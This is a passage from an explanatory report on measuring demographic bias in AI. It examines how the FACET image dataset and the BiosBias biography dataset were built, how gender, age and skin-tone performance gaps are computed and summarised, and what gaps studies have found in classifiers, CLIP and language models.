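*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) found that annotators agreed more about images with a face than about patches of skin, perhaps because a face gives more context. Many people in FACET appear small, partly hidden or turned away from the camera, so the labels for them may be less consistent than those in datasets of portraits.

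A tester can reduce the problem by using FACET's lighting labels. Annotators recorded the lighting on each person, partly because it affects perceived skin tone, and described 80% of people as well lit. The tester can repeat a comparison with only these people and see whether the result changes.

### Who the annotators were

The annotators worked for an outside company, which paid them an hourly wage that depended on their country. A chart in the Gustafson and colleagues paper shows that 165 of them passed the training:

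| Country | Annotators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51 | 31% |
| Philippines | 40 | 24% |
| Colombia | 21 | 13% |
| Kenya | 20 | 12% |
| Spain | 15 | 9% |
| Egypt | 14 | 8% |
| Taiwan | 4 | 2% |

The paper's appendix names seven countries that annotators came from, but the main text mentions six regions with one country each and leaves out Spain. The researchers wanted similar numbers of annotators from each region, but pass rates differed. Most tasks required good English. For skin tone, they relaxed this requirement and translated the instructions into Spanish to recruit a more varied group.

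Meta calls the annotators experts but did not define the term, as the trade news site Biometric Update noted in *Meta suggests an AI computer vision fairness standard*. Judging by the paper, it means people who had passed a test for the specific task, not people with professional knowledge of gender, ageing or skin. The researchers had no information on the annotators' own gender, age or skin tone, so nobody can check whether these affected the labels.

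Before each stage, annotators labelled practice images that the researchers had already labelled. To pass, they had to match the researchers' labels often enough, with a different threshold for each task. For the boxes, the overlap between an annotator's box and the researchers' box had to be at least 85% of the total area the two covered, and annotators also received individual feedback.

Gustafson and colleagues argue that this training screened out biased annotators, who would probably have failed the test. The test can catch people who label carelessly or disagree with most others, but not those who share the researchers' biases, because the researchers' own answers were the standard. If the researchers and an annotator both assume that a person with short hair and a tool belt is male, the annotator passes. When Meta launched FACET, it said that "the risk of mislabeling is real", but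 it didn't estimate how often mislabelling happens.

The instructions included examples meant to counter the most obvious stereotypes. For each occupation and attribute, annotators saw at least one person with a more stereotypically female appearance and at least one with a more stereotypically male appearance. The examples for "dancer" included a ballerina and a break-dancer. Each Monk skin tone value had four example images.

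### Stereotypes in the gender label

Gustafson and colleagues say they labelled gender presentation because nobody can determine a person's gender from a photograph, and trying to can harm people by misgendering them. They would have preferred people to describe themselves, but this was not possible with existing photographs. They also acknowledge that a short list of options can erase people who do not fit any of them.

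FACET leaves out race for similar reasons. It argues that photographs don't clearly show race and that racial labels can make bias worse. Earlier research also found that people can be distressed when others misclassify their race. FACET warns users not to treat skin tone as a substitute for race.

Another argument for perceived labels is that they are closer than self-descriptions to what an image model responds to. The model has no access to a person's gender identity, so any difference in its results for women and men must come from something visible in the picture.

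The main objection to the gender label is that it builds stereotypes into the test. Annotators judge how "stereotypically" female or male a person looks, so a woman with cropped hair and work clothes may be labelled male. They also see the whole picture, including the uniform and tools, and may use the occupation as a clue to gender. The groups in the test would then depend partly on the occupation, and this alone can produce a gender gap.

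An invented example shows how. Suppose that a model recognises 90% of firefighters in full gear and 60% of those without it, whatever their gender. The test set has 50 women, 20 of them in full gear, and 100 men, 40 of them in full gear. The true positive rate is then 72% for both. Now suppose that the annotators mistake the 20 women in full gear for men:

| | Women recognised | Men recognised | Gender gap |
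|---|---|---|---|
| Actual gender | 36 of 50 (72%) | 72 of 100 (72%) | 0 points |
| Annotators' labels | 18 of 30 (60%) | 90 of 120 (75%) | −15 points |

The test measures a gap of 15 points even though the model treats women and men identically. Labelling errors can also hide a real gap, depending on who is mislabelled and how well the model recognises them. Marking the women in full gear as "cannot be determined" would not fix this if the annotators still labelled the men in full gear as male.

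How much this matters in FACET is unknown. Having a second annotator label each person would have shown how often annotators disagree about gender presentation, but not the errors that both make for the same reason. Finding those errors would require photographs of people who had stated their own gender.

### Blurred faces

Mintun and colleagues blurred the faces and vehicle number plates in SA-1B, using an automatic detector called RetinaFace to find the faces. They do not release the unaltered photographs. FACET uses the same blurred images, which Meta calls "privacy protecting", so the faces in a FACET test are blurred except for any that the detector missed.

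Neither team reports whether FACET's annotators also saw the blurred versions. The annotators probably did, because Mintun and colleagues write that they removed the original data for safety and privacy reasons. The labels don't clearly show whether the faces were blurred. Annotators recorded glasses or sunglasses for 11% of people and facial hair for 12%, which would be hard but possible to see on a blurred face. They marked the face as visible for only 30% of people, and it is unclear whether a blurred face counted as visible.

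If the annotators saw blurred faces, they had to judge gender and age mainly from hair, clothing, body shape and surroundings. These features vary most with fashion and occupation, which strengthens the objection about stereotypes. If the annotators saw unblurred faces, the labels are probably more accurate, but they reflect information that the model does not receive. Blurring probably affects skin tone labels less, since it removes detail from a face but leaves most of its colour.

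Because faces in FACET are blurred, a model cannot rely much on facial features, and any gender gap must come mostly from other cues, such as hair, clothes, posture or background. The same model might have a larger or smaller gap on ordinary photographs, where faces are visible. It may also perform worse overall on FACET if it was trained on unblurred images.

Blurring could also distort comparisons if RetinaFace misses more faces in one group than in another, because that group's photographs would then contain more clear faces. Testers could check for this by counting the unblurred faces in each group, but no one appears to have published such a check for FACET.

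## Gender gaps in predicting occupation from biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues reported the first gender gaps for BiosBias when they published the dataset. They trained occupation classifiers on the biographies and measured the gap in each of the 28 occupations. The classifiers tended to do worse on whichever gender was underrepresented in an occupation. The gaps shrank but remained when the researchers scrubbed explicit gender indicators from the text and repeated the experiment.

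### The 2019 experiments

A classifier needs each biography in the form of numbers, and the researchers tried three ways of producing them:

- A bag of words records which words occur in the text and ignores their order. For Nancy Lee's invented biography, the entries for "surgery", "patient" and "she" would be 1 and the entry for "software" would be 0.
- Averaged word embeddings use a list of numbers for each word, chosen so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. The biography is represented by the average of its words' lists.
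- A recurrent neural network processes the words in order, forwards and backwards. It also learns an attention weight for each word, which determines how much the word contributes to the prediction.

For the first two, the researchers trained a separate logistic regression for each of the 28 occupations to score how well a biography fits that occupation. The predicted occupation is the one with the highest score. The neural network learns its representation and its predictions together.

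For the scrubbed version, the researchers deleted the person's first name and eleven words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They then calculated the correlation, across the 28 occupations, between the gender gap and the share of women:

| Representation | With gender indicators | Scrubbed |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
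| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the gap rises in a straight line with the share of women, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. All six correlations are high, so the pattern does not depend on one type of classifier.

With unscrubbed text, the gender gap probably arises because gender words help a classifier predict occupation. About nine in ten nurses in BiosBias are women, so a classifier trained on it can learn to treat "she" as evidence for "nurse" and against "surgeon". This makes its predictions more accurate on average, but less accurate for male nurses and female surgeons. Consistent with this, swapping the gender words changed some predictions.

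The correlation does not measure the size of the gaps. A classifier whose gaps ranged from −1 to +1 percentage points could have the same correlation as one whose gaps ranged from −30 to +30. This is why scrubbing could shrink the gaps noticeably while lowering the correlation only a little.

### How a gap reduces a minority's share

The proof by De-Arteaga and colleagues that a lower true positive rate shrinks a minority's share of a shortlist takes only a few steps. Let *s* be the share of women in an occupation, *W* the true positive rate for women and *M* the rate for men. The classifier correctly identifies a fraction *sW* of everyone in the occupation who is a woman and a fraction (1 − *s*)*M* who is a man, so:

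share of women among those correctly identified = *sW* / (*sW* + (1 − *s*)*M*)

The ratio of women to men starts at *s* / (1 − *s*), and the classifier multiplies it by *W* / *M*. If *W* is smaller than *M*, the share of women falls.

De-Arteaga and colleagues state this result for a gender that makes up less than half of the occupation, and call it compounding because an existing imbalance gets worse. The algebra also holds for a gender in the majority, but a lower rate for that gender would move the occupation towards balance.

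Surgeons are their worked example. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, and the bag-of-words classifier with gender indicators recognises 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men, a gap of −16.5 points. Scaled up to 10,000 surgeons, the numbers are:

| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 1,460 | 8,540 | 14.6% |
| Correctly identified | 796 | 6,063 | 11.6% |

The fall from 14.6% to 11.6% is a loss of about a fifth of women's original share. The 11.6% also covers only true positives. A real search for surgeons would return some people who are not surgeons, and if many of them were women, women's share of the whole list could be higher than 11.6%. That would not help the female surgeons whom the search missed.

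De-Arteaga and colleagues connect the result to an argument in political philosophy that people have a moral duty not to act in ways that are informed by past injustices and make them worse. If women are rare among surgeons partly because of past discrimination, a classifier that learned from that rarity and then misclassifies female surgeons compounds the injustice, even if nobody intended it to.

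### Ten rounds of selection

The researchers then simulated ten rounds of using such a classifier. The people it correctly identified in each round became the entire candidate pool for the next.

The simulation used the recurrent network's results. The researchers fitted a straight line to predict the gap from the share of women, then used the predicted gap to calculate the share in the next round. That share also depends on the rates themselves. Rates of 60% and 80% have the same gap as rates of 70% and 90%, but reduce the minority's share more. The results are therefore ranges, and the imbalance grows in all of them.

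The published formula for this step contains a sign error. It adds the gap to the minority's rate to get the majority's rate, instead of subtracting it. If the minority's rate is 60% and the majority's is 80%, the gap is −20 points, and adding it would give the majority a rate of 40%. The minority's share would then grow from round to round, but it shrinks in the published curves, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

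If the classifier kept correctly identifying 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male surgeons, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 11.6% after one round, 4.4% after five and 1.2% after ten. The decline is faster in the simulation because the predicted gap also widens as women's share falls.

This illustrates a feedback loop and is not a forecast for any profession. In it, nobody new enters the pool, and a surgeon whom the classifier misses once never returns. Real surgeons can find work in other ways, and medical schools produce new ones every year. The straight line is also a weak point, because it comes from comparing different occupations at one time. It shows that surgeons have a more negative gap than teachers, but not that the gap for surgeons would widen if women left surgery.

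### Why scrubbing falls short

If women's and men's biographies in the same occupation differed only in the words that scrubbing deletes, the scrubbed biographies would be statistically identical, and any classifier would have the same true positive rate for both genders. Gaps that remain after scrubbing therefore show that the biographies differ in other ways.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed biographies. They took biographies of 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender. Because the set was balanced within each occupation, guessing would be right 50% of the time, even if the occupation were known. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%.

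The balancing matters because occupation itself reveals gender. *TaCo* (2023), which describes a method for removing gender information from text representations, calculates that knowing only a person's occupation is enough to guess their gender with 62% accuracy in BiosBias. Prost and colleagues also tried to predict gender from what an occupation classifier had learned, and accuracy fell from 86% to 68% after scrubbing. But they do not describe balancing the data, so much of that 68% could come from occupation alone.

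To find which words indicate gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues added up the attention weights in the neural network that predicted gender. Five words consistently had the highest totals: "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". In every occupation, the occupation classifier gave "women" more weight when it was trained on scrubbed text, and the pattern was similar for the other words. The researchers conclude that the classifier uses these words as proxies for the missing pronouns.

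Attention is only indirect evidence, because a high weight on a word does not show which way the word pushes the prediction. "Women" can also be real evidence about a job, for instance in the biography of a doctor who specialises in women's health, though it is harder to see how "husband" could be. The researchers point out that the network attended to "women" even in occupations with little or no gender gap, so using gender information does not always produce a gap.

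Deleting more words is impractical because too many are correlated with gender, as the researchers found when they plotted every word's correlation. Some of these correlations may come from how women and men describe themselves, and others from their specialisms. For example, if female surgeons mention breast surgery more often and male surgeons mention orthopaedics more often, deleting those terms would also delete the best evidence that they are surgeons.

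Scrubbing only the training data can backfire. When the researchers used biographies that still contained "she", the network trained on scrubbed text gave the word more attention than the network trained on the full text did. "She" never appeared in the scrubbed training data, but its embedding resembles those of other female words, which the network had learned to use. A recruiter who relied on scrubbing would therefore have to scrub every new biography as well.

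Prost and colleagues trained a similar neural network and scrubbed a longer list of words. Scrubbing reduced the average size of the gap from 9.1 to 7.0 points, leaving more than three-quarters of it, and lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 80.4%. Methods that alter the embeddings or the training process have had mixed results.

### Reducing 28 gaps to one number

Comparing two classifiers on 28 separate gaps is awkward, so most papers summarise them. The formulas below use *g* for the gap in one occupation, and Σ means adding up over all occupations, of which there are *n*:

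- mean absolute gap = Σ|*g*| / *n*
- mean square gap = Σ*g*² / *n*
- root mean square gap = √(Σ*g*² / *n*)
- total variation distance = ½ Σ |P(prediction is this occupation | woman) − P(prediction is this occupation | man)|

Prost and colleagues report the mean absolute gap. *What's in a Name?* (2019), an early paper on reducing bias in BiosBias, used the root mean square instead and reported 17.3 points before any correction. Squaring gives large gaps extra influence, so one gap of 20 points counts as much as four gaps of 10. Taking the root converts the result back to percentage points without changing how classifiers rank.

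The total variation distance compares the occupations that a classifier assigns to women with those it assigns to men, whether or not its predictions are correct. It is zero when women and men receive each label at the same rate, which is demographic parity, not equality of opportunity.

A hypothetical test set shows how these measures can disagree. It has 100 women (80 nurses and 20 surgeons) and 100 men (20 nurses and 80 surgeons). A model that misclassifies a nurse always labels them a surgeon, and vice versa.

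| | Model A | Model B | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses recognised | 72 of 80 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 80 of 80 |
| Male nurses recognised | 16 of 20 (80%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 20 of 20 |
| Female surgeons recognised | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 20 of 20 |
| Male surgeons recognised | 72 of 80 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 80 of 80 |
| Gender gaps (nurse, surgeon) | +10, −10 | +15, 0 | 0, 0 |
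| Mean absolute gap | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Mean square gap | 100 | 112.5 | 0 |
| Root mean square gap | 10 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Women and men labelled nurse | 76% and 24% | 68% and 29% | 80% and 20% |
| Total variation distance | 52 | 39 | 60 |

Model B has the smaller mean absolute gap, but Model A has the smaller root mean square gap because none of its gaps is as large as 15. Model B scores much better than Model A on total variation distance, although it makes almost twice as many mistakes. The perfect model scores worst on that measure.

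Such disagreements also occur in practice. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of reducing bias in Meta's language model Llama-3.1. One, a prompting method, lowered the overall difference in true positive rate between women and men from 6.05 to 5.72 points but raised the root mean square gap from 28.5 to 30.4.

### Language models without training on BiosBias

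The 2019 classifiers were trained on BiosBias itself, so their gaps partly reflect the mix of women and men in its training set. Large language models can do the task without training on BiosBias (zero-shot). Any gap then comes from what the model learned elsewhere, or from differences in how much the biographies reveal about occupation.

The broadest zero-shot comparison so far is in Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*. They gave 30,000 biographies from the test set to 16 openly available language models with between 0.36 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and forced each model to answer with one of the 28 occupations. The table shows six of the models. Its last two rows follow from the dataset's own counts:

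| Classifier | Accuracy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 20.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.1% | 28.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 13.9% | 24.3 |
| Always answers "professor" | 30.0% | 0 |
| Always correct | 100% | about 22.7 |

SmolLM2-1.7B is the fairest of the 16 models by total variation distance, but it is less accurate than a program that labels everyone a professor. That program would get a perfect fairness score of 0, while a classifier that made no mistakes would score about 22.7, because the women and men in BiosBias hold each occupation at different rates.

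If a model made the same mistakes for women as for men within each occupation, its distance could not be higher than 22.7, because mistakes unrelated to gender can only reduce the difference between the two groups. Ten of the 16 models exceed 22.7, three of them by about five points or more. Chance differences between the sample and the full dataset could explain an excess of a fraction of a point, but are unlikely to explain one of five points. The mistakes of at least some models therefore depend on gender. This comparison doesn't show which occupations are affected, and Kher and colleagues do not report true positive rates for women and men, so the gender gaps of these models remain unknown.

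Lin and colleagues report gaps for two models on a reduced version of BiosBias. Before any correction, Llama-3.1 correctly predicted the occupations of 76.4% of the women and 69.2% of the men, and its root mean square gap was 28.5 points. Llama-3.2 had similar accuracy and a gap of 25.6 points. Both models were more accurate for women overall, yet had large gaps in individual occupations.

These gaps are much larger than the 17.3 points in *What's in a Name?*, but they don't show that language models are more biased than the classifiers of 2019. The reduced dataset may contain very few women or men in some occupations, so chance alone could produce large gaps. A zero-shot model also gets no examples of how BiosBias uses labels such as "professor" and "teacher", whereas a trained classifier learns from thousands.

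The direction of the gaps appears similar. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) found that four open models had higher true positive rates when the first name in a biography matched the occupation's gender stereotype.

### Models trained on synthetic biographies

Language models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, which could create a feedback loop similar to the one in the 2019 simulation. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. They first trained it on 27,752 real biographies, with equal numbers from each occupation. Then they had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds.

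The researchers produced the synthetic biographies in two ways. In the "seeded" version, the model continued a real biography from its first 30 tokens. In the "few-shot" version, they gave it three real biographies as examples and had it write a new one for a given occupation. They also compared cumulative training, in which each round continued from the previous round's model, with training that restarted from the same point each time. As a control, they kept training one model on the real biographies.

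The table shows the root mean square gap in percentage points. The paper's main text defines its summary measure as the mean square, but the figures are square roots of that.

| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Seeded, cumulative | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
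| Few-shot, cumulative | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Seeded, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Every synthetic run has a larger gap than the control in every round, which is good evidence that the synthetic text, and not just the extra training, widened the gaps. After one round of cumulative seeded training, the gap had already grown by 2.7 points, while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had hardly changed (from 42.1% to 42.0%).

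In the cumulative few-shot run, however, the gap peaked in the second round and then fell almost to its starting value. This fall is not much of an improvement, because the model was failing more generally by then. Its MMLU score had dropped to 24.6%, roughly the level of guessing, and its accuracy on occupations had fallen from 80.1% to 71.7%.

These gaps are not comparable with those from the 28-way tests, because the model chose between only two occupations. Nurses were always paired with physicians, attorneys with paralegals, and surgeons with dentists. The size of the gap depends heavily on the paired occupation. In the cumulative seeded run, the gap for nurses grew from about +9 to +43 points and the gap for attorneys from −21 to −49 (Proskurina and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their signs are reversed here). The gap for surgeons never exceeded about 5 points. In BiosBias,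 surgeons and dentists are both mostly men, so a gender stereotype would not help a model choose between them. A test that paired surgeons with nurses might well have found a large gap.

The researchers used only one small model and acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. Their result is a reason to check models trained on synthetic text for bias, but it is not a general estimate of how much bias such training adds.

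### Current frontier models

No one appears to have published BiosBias gender gaps for the most capable current models. The largest model in the comparison by Kher and colleagues has 9 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far more capable. Higher accuracy limits how large a gap can be. A model that recognises 95% of surgeons cannot miss a large share of the men, who are the majority, but it could recognise every man and still miss a third of the women, who are only about 15% of the total.

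Researchers have examined newer models mainly by asking them to invent people. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) asked 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, to make up personas and compared the occupations they gave to women and men. All 12 showed some of the same stereotypes, but how strong these were varied a lot between models. The paper measures the overall gap by summing the absolute differences between the occupation distributions for women and men, which gives twice the total variation distance.

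Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 at successive stages of training by prompting it to write stories about workers whose gender was not stated. After the final stage, the odds that it would write about a woman were 3.14 times as high as for the base model, but the differences between stereotypically male and female occupations persisted. Neither study can replace a test on BiosBias, because both deal with invented people.

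### Whether models have already seen the answers

Language models may have an advantage on BiosBias that the 2019 classifiers lacked. The biographies come from Common Crawl, which is also a standard source of training text for language models. On the original web page, the sentence stating the person's occupation comes immediately before the text given to the model. A model that memorised the full biography during training could recall that sentence instead of inferring the occupation from the text. No published study appears to have tested this on BiosBias, so it is an inference from the source of the biographies.

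*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), which examined a large training set derived from Common Crawl, distinguishes two forms of this problem, known as contamination. In one, the training text contains only the test question. In the other, it also contains the answer, which makes the test unsuitable for measuring performance. BiosBias is at risk of the second form because the first sentence of each original biography states the person's occupation. Using only the official test set does not help, since a model that learned from the original web pages could have seen biographies from both the training and test sets.

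Models could also have seen the answers in copies of the dataset, because some copies include each biography's occupation label. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found no cases in the training set it examined where hosting a dataset online had exposed both questions and answers, but that finding dates from 2021 and covers only one collection.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' own classifiers also had a weak connection to the source of the biographies, because their word embeddings came from a different part of Common Crawl. But embeddings store how words are generally used, so they are very unlikely to have preserved the first sentence of a particular person's biography.

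The results so far do not suggest that small models have memorised many of the answers. The best of the 16 models was right 74.6% of the time, less often than the network that Prost and colleagues trained in 2019, although the two were tested on different biographies. Larger models generally memorise more, so contamination could be a bigger problem in a test of frontier models.

Contamination would inflate accuracy, but its effect on the gender gap is harder to predict. If a model had memorized women's and men's biographies equally well, both true positive rates would rise and the gap would probably shrink, hiding a bias that would reappear on biographies of new people. If it had mainly memorized people whose biographies appear on many websites, and more of them were men, the gap would shift in men's favour for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

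Researchers could check whether a model has memorized the biographies by giving it one without the first sentence and asking it to supply that sentence, including the person's name. They could also collect biographies published after the model's training data ended and compare the gender gaps on old and new texts. BiosBias's collection code would make the second test fairly easy, as long as the new biographies were of people who were not already online under the same job title.

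## Gender, age and skin tone gaps in predicting occupation from images

Image classifiers, like the text classifiers tested on BiosBias, recognise some occupations more reliably for women and others for men. Gustafson and colleagues published the first such gaps for FACET in 2023, and the largest was 21.7 points, for dancers. Researchers have since used FACET to test chatbots that answer questions about images. Those results depend so heavily on the wording of the question that the same model can appear to favour women in one version of the test and men in another.

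### The FACET classification test

Gustafson and colleagues test a classifier in five steps:

1. Keep the photographs with exactly one annotated person, about 21,000 of the 31,702.
2. Have the model score all 52 categories for each photograph, and take the highest-scoring one as its answer.
3. Count the answer as correct if it matches either of the person's labels.
4. For each category, calculate the true positive rate for each group.
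5. Subtract one group's rate from the other's, provided that both groups have at least 50 examples.

The first step is necessary because the classifier assigns one label to the whole photograph. If a picture shows a female nurse with a male patient, the label "nurse" cannot be tied to either person. Some of the remaining pictures may show other people, because annotators drew boxes only around people who matched one of the 52 categories.

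The second step changes slightly for a model trained on ImageNet-21k. The model already scores each of that dataset's thousands of categories, so the tester ignores all but FACET's 52.

Each photograph in this task has only one annotated person, so the researchers could also have counted false positives by assigning each wrong prediction to that person's group. They used only recall, partly because false positives can't be assigned to a group in some of FACET's other tasks, and partly because they wanted a measure that does not depend on how common a category is within a group.

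Precision, the share of people the model labels as nurses who are nurses, fails that requirement. Suppose a model recognises 80% of nurses and wrongly labels 5% of everyone else as a nurse, whatever their gender. Among 1,000 women, 100 of them nurses, it labels 80 nurses and 45 other women as nurses, a precision of 64%. Among 1,000 men, 20 of them nurses, it labels 16 nurses and 49 other men as nurses, a precision of 25%. Precision differs only because more of the women are nurses.

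The paper defines disparity as a difference but mistakenly explains it as if it were a ratio, with values above 1 meaning better performance on the first group and values below 1 meaning better performance on the second. The threshold should be 0, which is the value the paper gives for a perfectly fair model. Under the stated rule, CLIP's gap for nurses, 0.129 in favour of women, would count as a gap in favour of men. The published results use the correct threshold.

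### CLIP's gender gaps in 2023

The researchers tested ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP. The table shows the ten largest gaps in each direction, as women minus men in percentage points:

| Women recognised more often | Gap | Men recognised more often | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer | +21.7 | Gardener | −16.4 |
| Retailer | +17.0 | Craftsman | −13.6 |
| Reporter | +16.0 | Laborer | −10.3 |
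| Nurse | +12.9 | Skateboarder | −8.8 |
| Student | +12.8 | Prayer | −8.8 |
| Gymnast | +8.5 | Waiter | −8.3 |
| Painter | +6.1 | Speaker | −5.4 |
| Hairdresser | +5.2 | Guitarist | −4.0 |
| Climber | +5.1 | Singer | −1.6 |
| Horseman | +4.5 | Lawman | −1.4 |

Gustafson and colleagues point out that the gaps for nurses and hairdressers match gender stereotypes. So do the gaps for dancers and gymnasts, and the gaps in the opposite direction for craftsmen, laborers and skateboarders. Gardeners are a less clear case because gardening is a male-dominated trade but also a hobby for people of any gender.

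Several large gaps don't match any obvious stereotype. Retailers, reporters and students are not strongly associated with women, but their gaps are similar to or larger than the gap for nurses. The gaps for climbers and horsemen, if anything, go against stereotype. The wording of the category names doesn't explain the pattern either. "Waiter" and "horseman" are both masculine words, but CLIP does worse on women for "waiter" and better on women for "horseman".

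False positives help explain the gap for retailers. CLIP's true negative rate, the share of non-retailers it correctly excludes, was 3.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not retailers, CLIP would wrongly label about 38 more women than men as retailers. It seems to apply the label more readily to women in general, which raises its recall for female retailers without making it any better at identifying retailers.

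Tennis players had the next largest difference, 3.0 points in the other direction, so CLIP wrongly labels men as tennis players more often than it does women. The difference for nurses must be smaller than that, but because most people in the test are not nurses, even a difference of one or two points could wrongly add many women to the results of a search for nurses.

Other image models have a similar gap for nurses. Meta reported +21.4 points for SEERv2, which it trained on unfiltered Instagram pictures, and +23.9 for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, compared with +16.9 for DINOv2. Across all categories, however, DINOv2 had slightly larger gender gaps than OpenCLIP, so a model's gap for nurses is a poor guide to its overall bias. Meta suggests the differences come from the training data, but did not test this by retraining the models on other data.

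Larger versions of CLIP have gaps too. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* tested ViT-L/14 on 18 FACET categories before trying to reduce its bias. The mean absolute gap was 8.9 points and the largest was 49.8. The category with the largest gap accounts for almost a third of the total, and the other 17 average about 6.5 points.

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) measured the same model's bias on 42 categories before removing parts of the network. It left out ten others, including patient, student and speaker, which it calls "prediction sinks", presumably because the model chose them too often. The model was right 64.3% of the time, with statistically significant gender disparities in 19 categories and age disparities in seven. The test used 25,416 images, more than the 21,000 with one annotated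 person, so some must show several. The results are therefore not a direct update of the 2023 ones.

### Age gaps

Gustafson and colleagues compared CLIP's results by age group with those of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k. The table shows the true positive rates, in per cent, for every category with one of the five largest age gaps in either model. A dash means the group was too small.

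| Category | CLIP: younger | Middle | Older | ImageNet-21k: younger | Middle | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 57.5 | 72.8 | 86.2 | 47.2 | 53.4 | 59.3 |
| Ballplayer | 60.6 | 75.5 | – | 57.6 | 77.4 | – |
| Guitarist | 70.3 | 80.2 | 65.5 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 36.4 |
| Speaker | 17.6 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 13.7 | 25.7 | 30.6 |
| Laborer | 49.0 | 52.7 | 61.7 | 48.1 | 52.9 | 66.0 |
| Painter | 56.5 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 37.0 | 43.1 | 57.8 |
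| Guard | 44.6 | 32.9 | – | 48.5 | 31.7 | – |

CLIP's 28.7-point gap between younger and older sellers is larger than any of its gender gaps. The comparison is slightly more likely to show a larger gap for age, because an age gap is the difference between the best and worst of up to three groups, while a gender gap compares only two.

For both models, the direction of the age gap depends on the occupation. They recognise older sellers, speakers and laborers more often than younger ones, but younger guitarists and guards more often than older ones. Averaging over all categories would hide most of these differences.

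Three categories (ballplayer, speaker and laborer) are among the five largest gaps for both models, although the paper's caption counts only two. A ResNet-50, an older type of network also trained on ImageNet-21k, shares four of its five largest gaps with the transformer. Both ImageNet-21k models recognise older painters far more often than younger ones, while CLIP has little age gap for painters. This suggests that the training data affect age gaps more than the type of network does, although three models are too few to be sure.

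### Finding a person and naming an occupation

FACET's best-known skin tone result comes from person detection, a task that does not involve occupations. A detector draws a box around each person it finds, and the tester compares the box with the one an annotator drew. The detector succeeds if the overlap is a large enough share of the total area that the two boxes cover. Gustafson and colleagues report recall at several thresholds, including a lenient one of 50% and a stricter one of 75%:

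| Detector | Monk value | Recall at 50% | Recall at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 1 (lightest) | 98.4% | 85.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 10 (darkest) | 96.5% | 80.4% |
| DETR | 1 (lightest) | 99.0% | 93.3% |
| DETR | 10 (darkest) | 98.2% | 90.1% |

At the stricter threshold, Faster R-CNN's recall is 4.6 points lower for the darkest skin tone than for the lightest. At the lenient threshold, the difference is only 1.9 points, so the detector usually finds people with the darkest skin but places the box less accurately. DETR, a newer design, shows the same pattern with smaller differences.

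The skin tone gap in recall varies with hair type. The researchers compared Faster R-CNN's recall at the stricter threshold for people with the three lightest skin tones and people with the three darkest. From the lighter group to the darker, recall fell from 87.8% to 77.5% for bald people and from 87.3% to 80.9% for people with coily hair, but rose from 84.8% to 85.6% for people with straight hair. For people with dreadlocks, it fell from 94.8% to 85.7%, though at the lenient threshold it was about 98% for both groups. FACET has only 296 people with dreadlocks, so the figures for them are uncertain.

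These results matter for systems that have to locate pedestrians, such as driver-assistance cameras, but they do not show that a model is worse at recognising a nurse with dark skin as a nurse.

Detic, a detector that accepts category names, must both find a person and match them to a category. At the lenient threshold, it found 55.3% of younger backpackers and 35.3% of older ones, a gap of 20.0 points that shrank to 14.1 at the stricter threshold. If the boxes were the main problem, the gap should grow at the stricter threshold, as it did for skin tone. Gustafson and colleagues therefore think that Detic has more trouble recognising the category than drawing the box.

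### Chatbots and the wording of the question

Generative vision-language models, such as GPT-4o and LLaVA, write an answer instead of scoring a fixed list of labels. The tester therefore has to turn FACET into questions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts*, measured occupation recall for nine of these models. Two other studies used FACET to examine how bias arises inside the models: Ji, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis*, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*. Their tests differ from the 2023 one in almost every respect:

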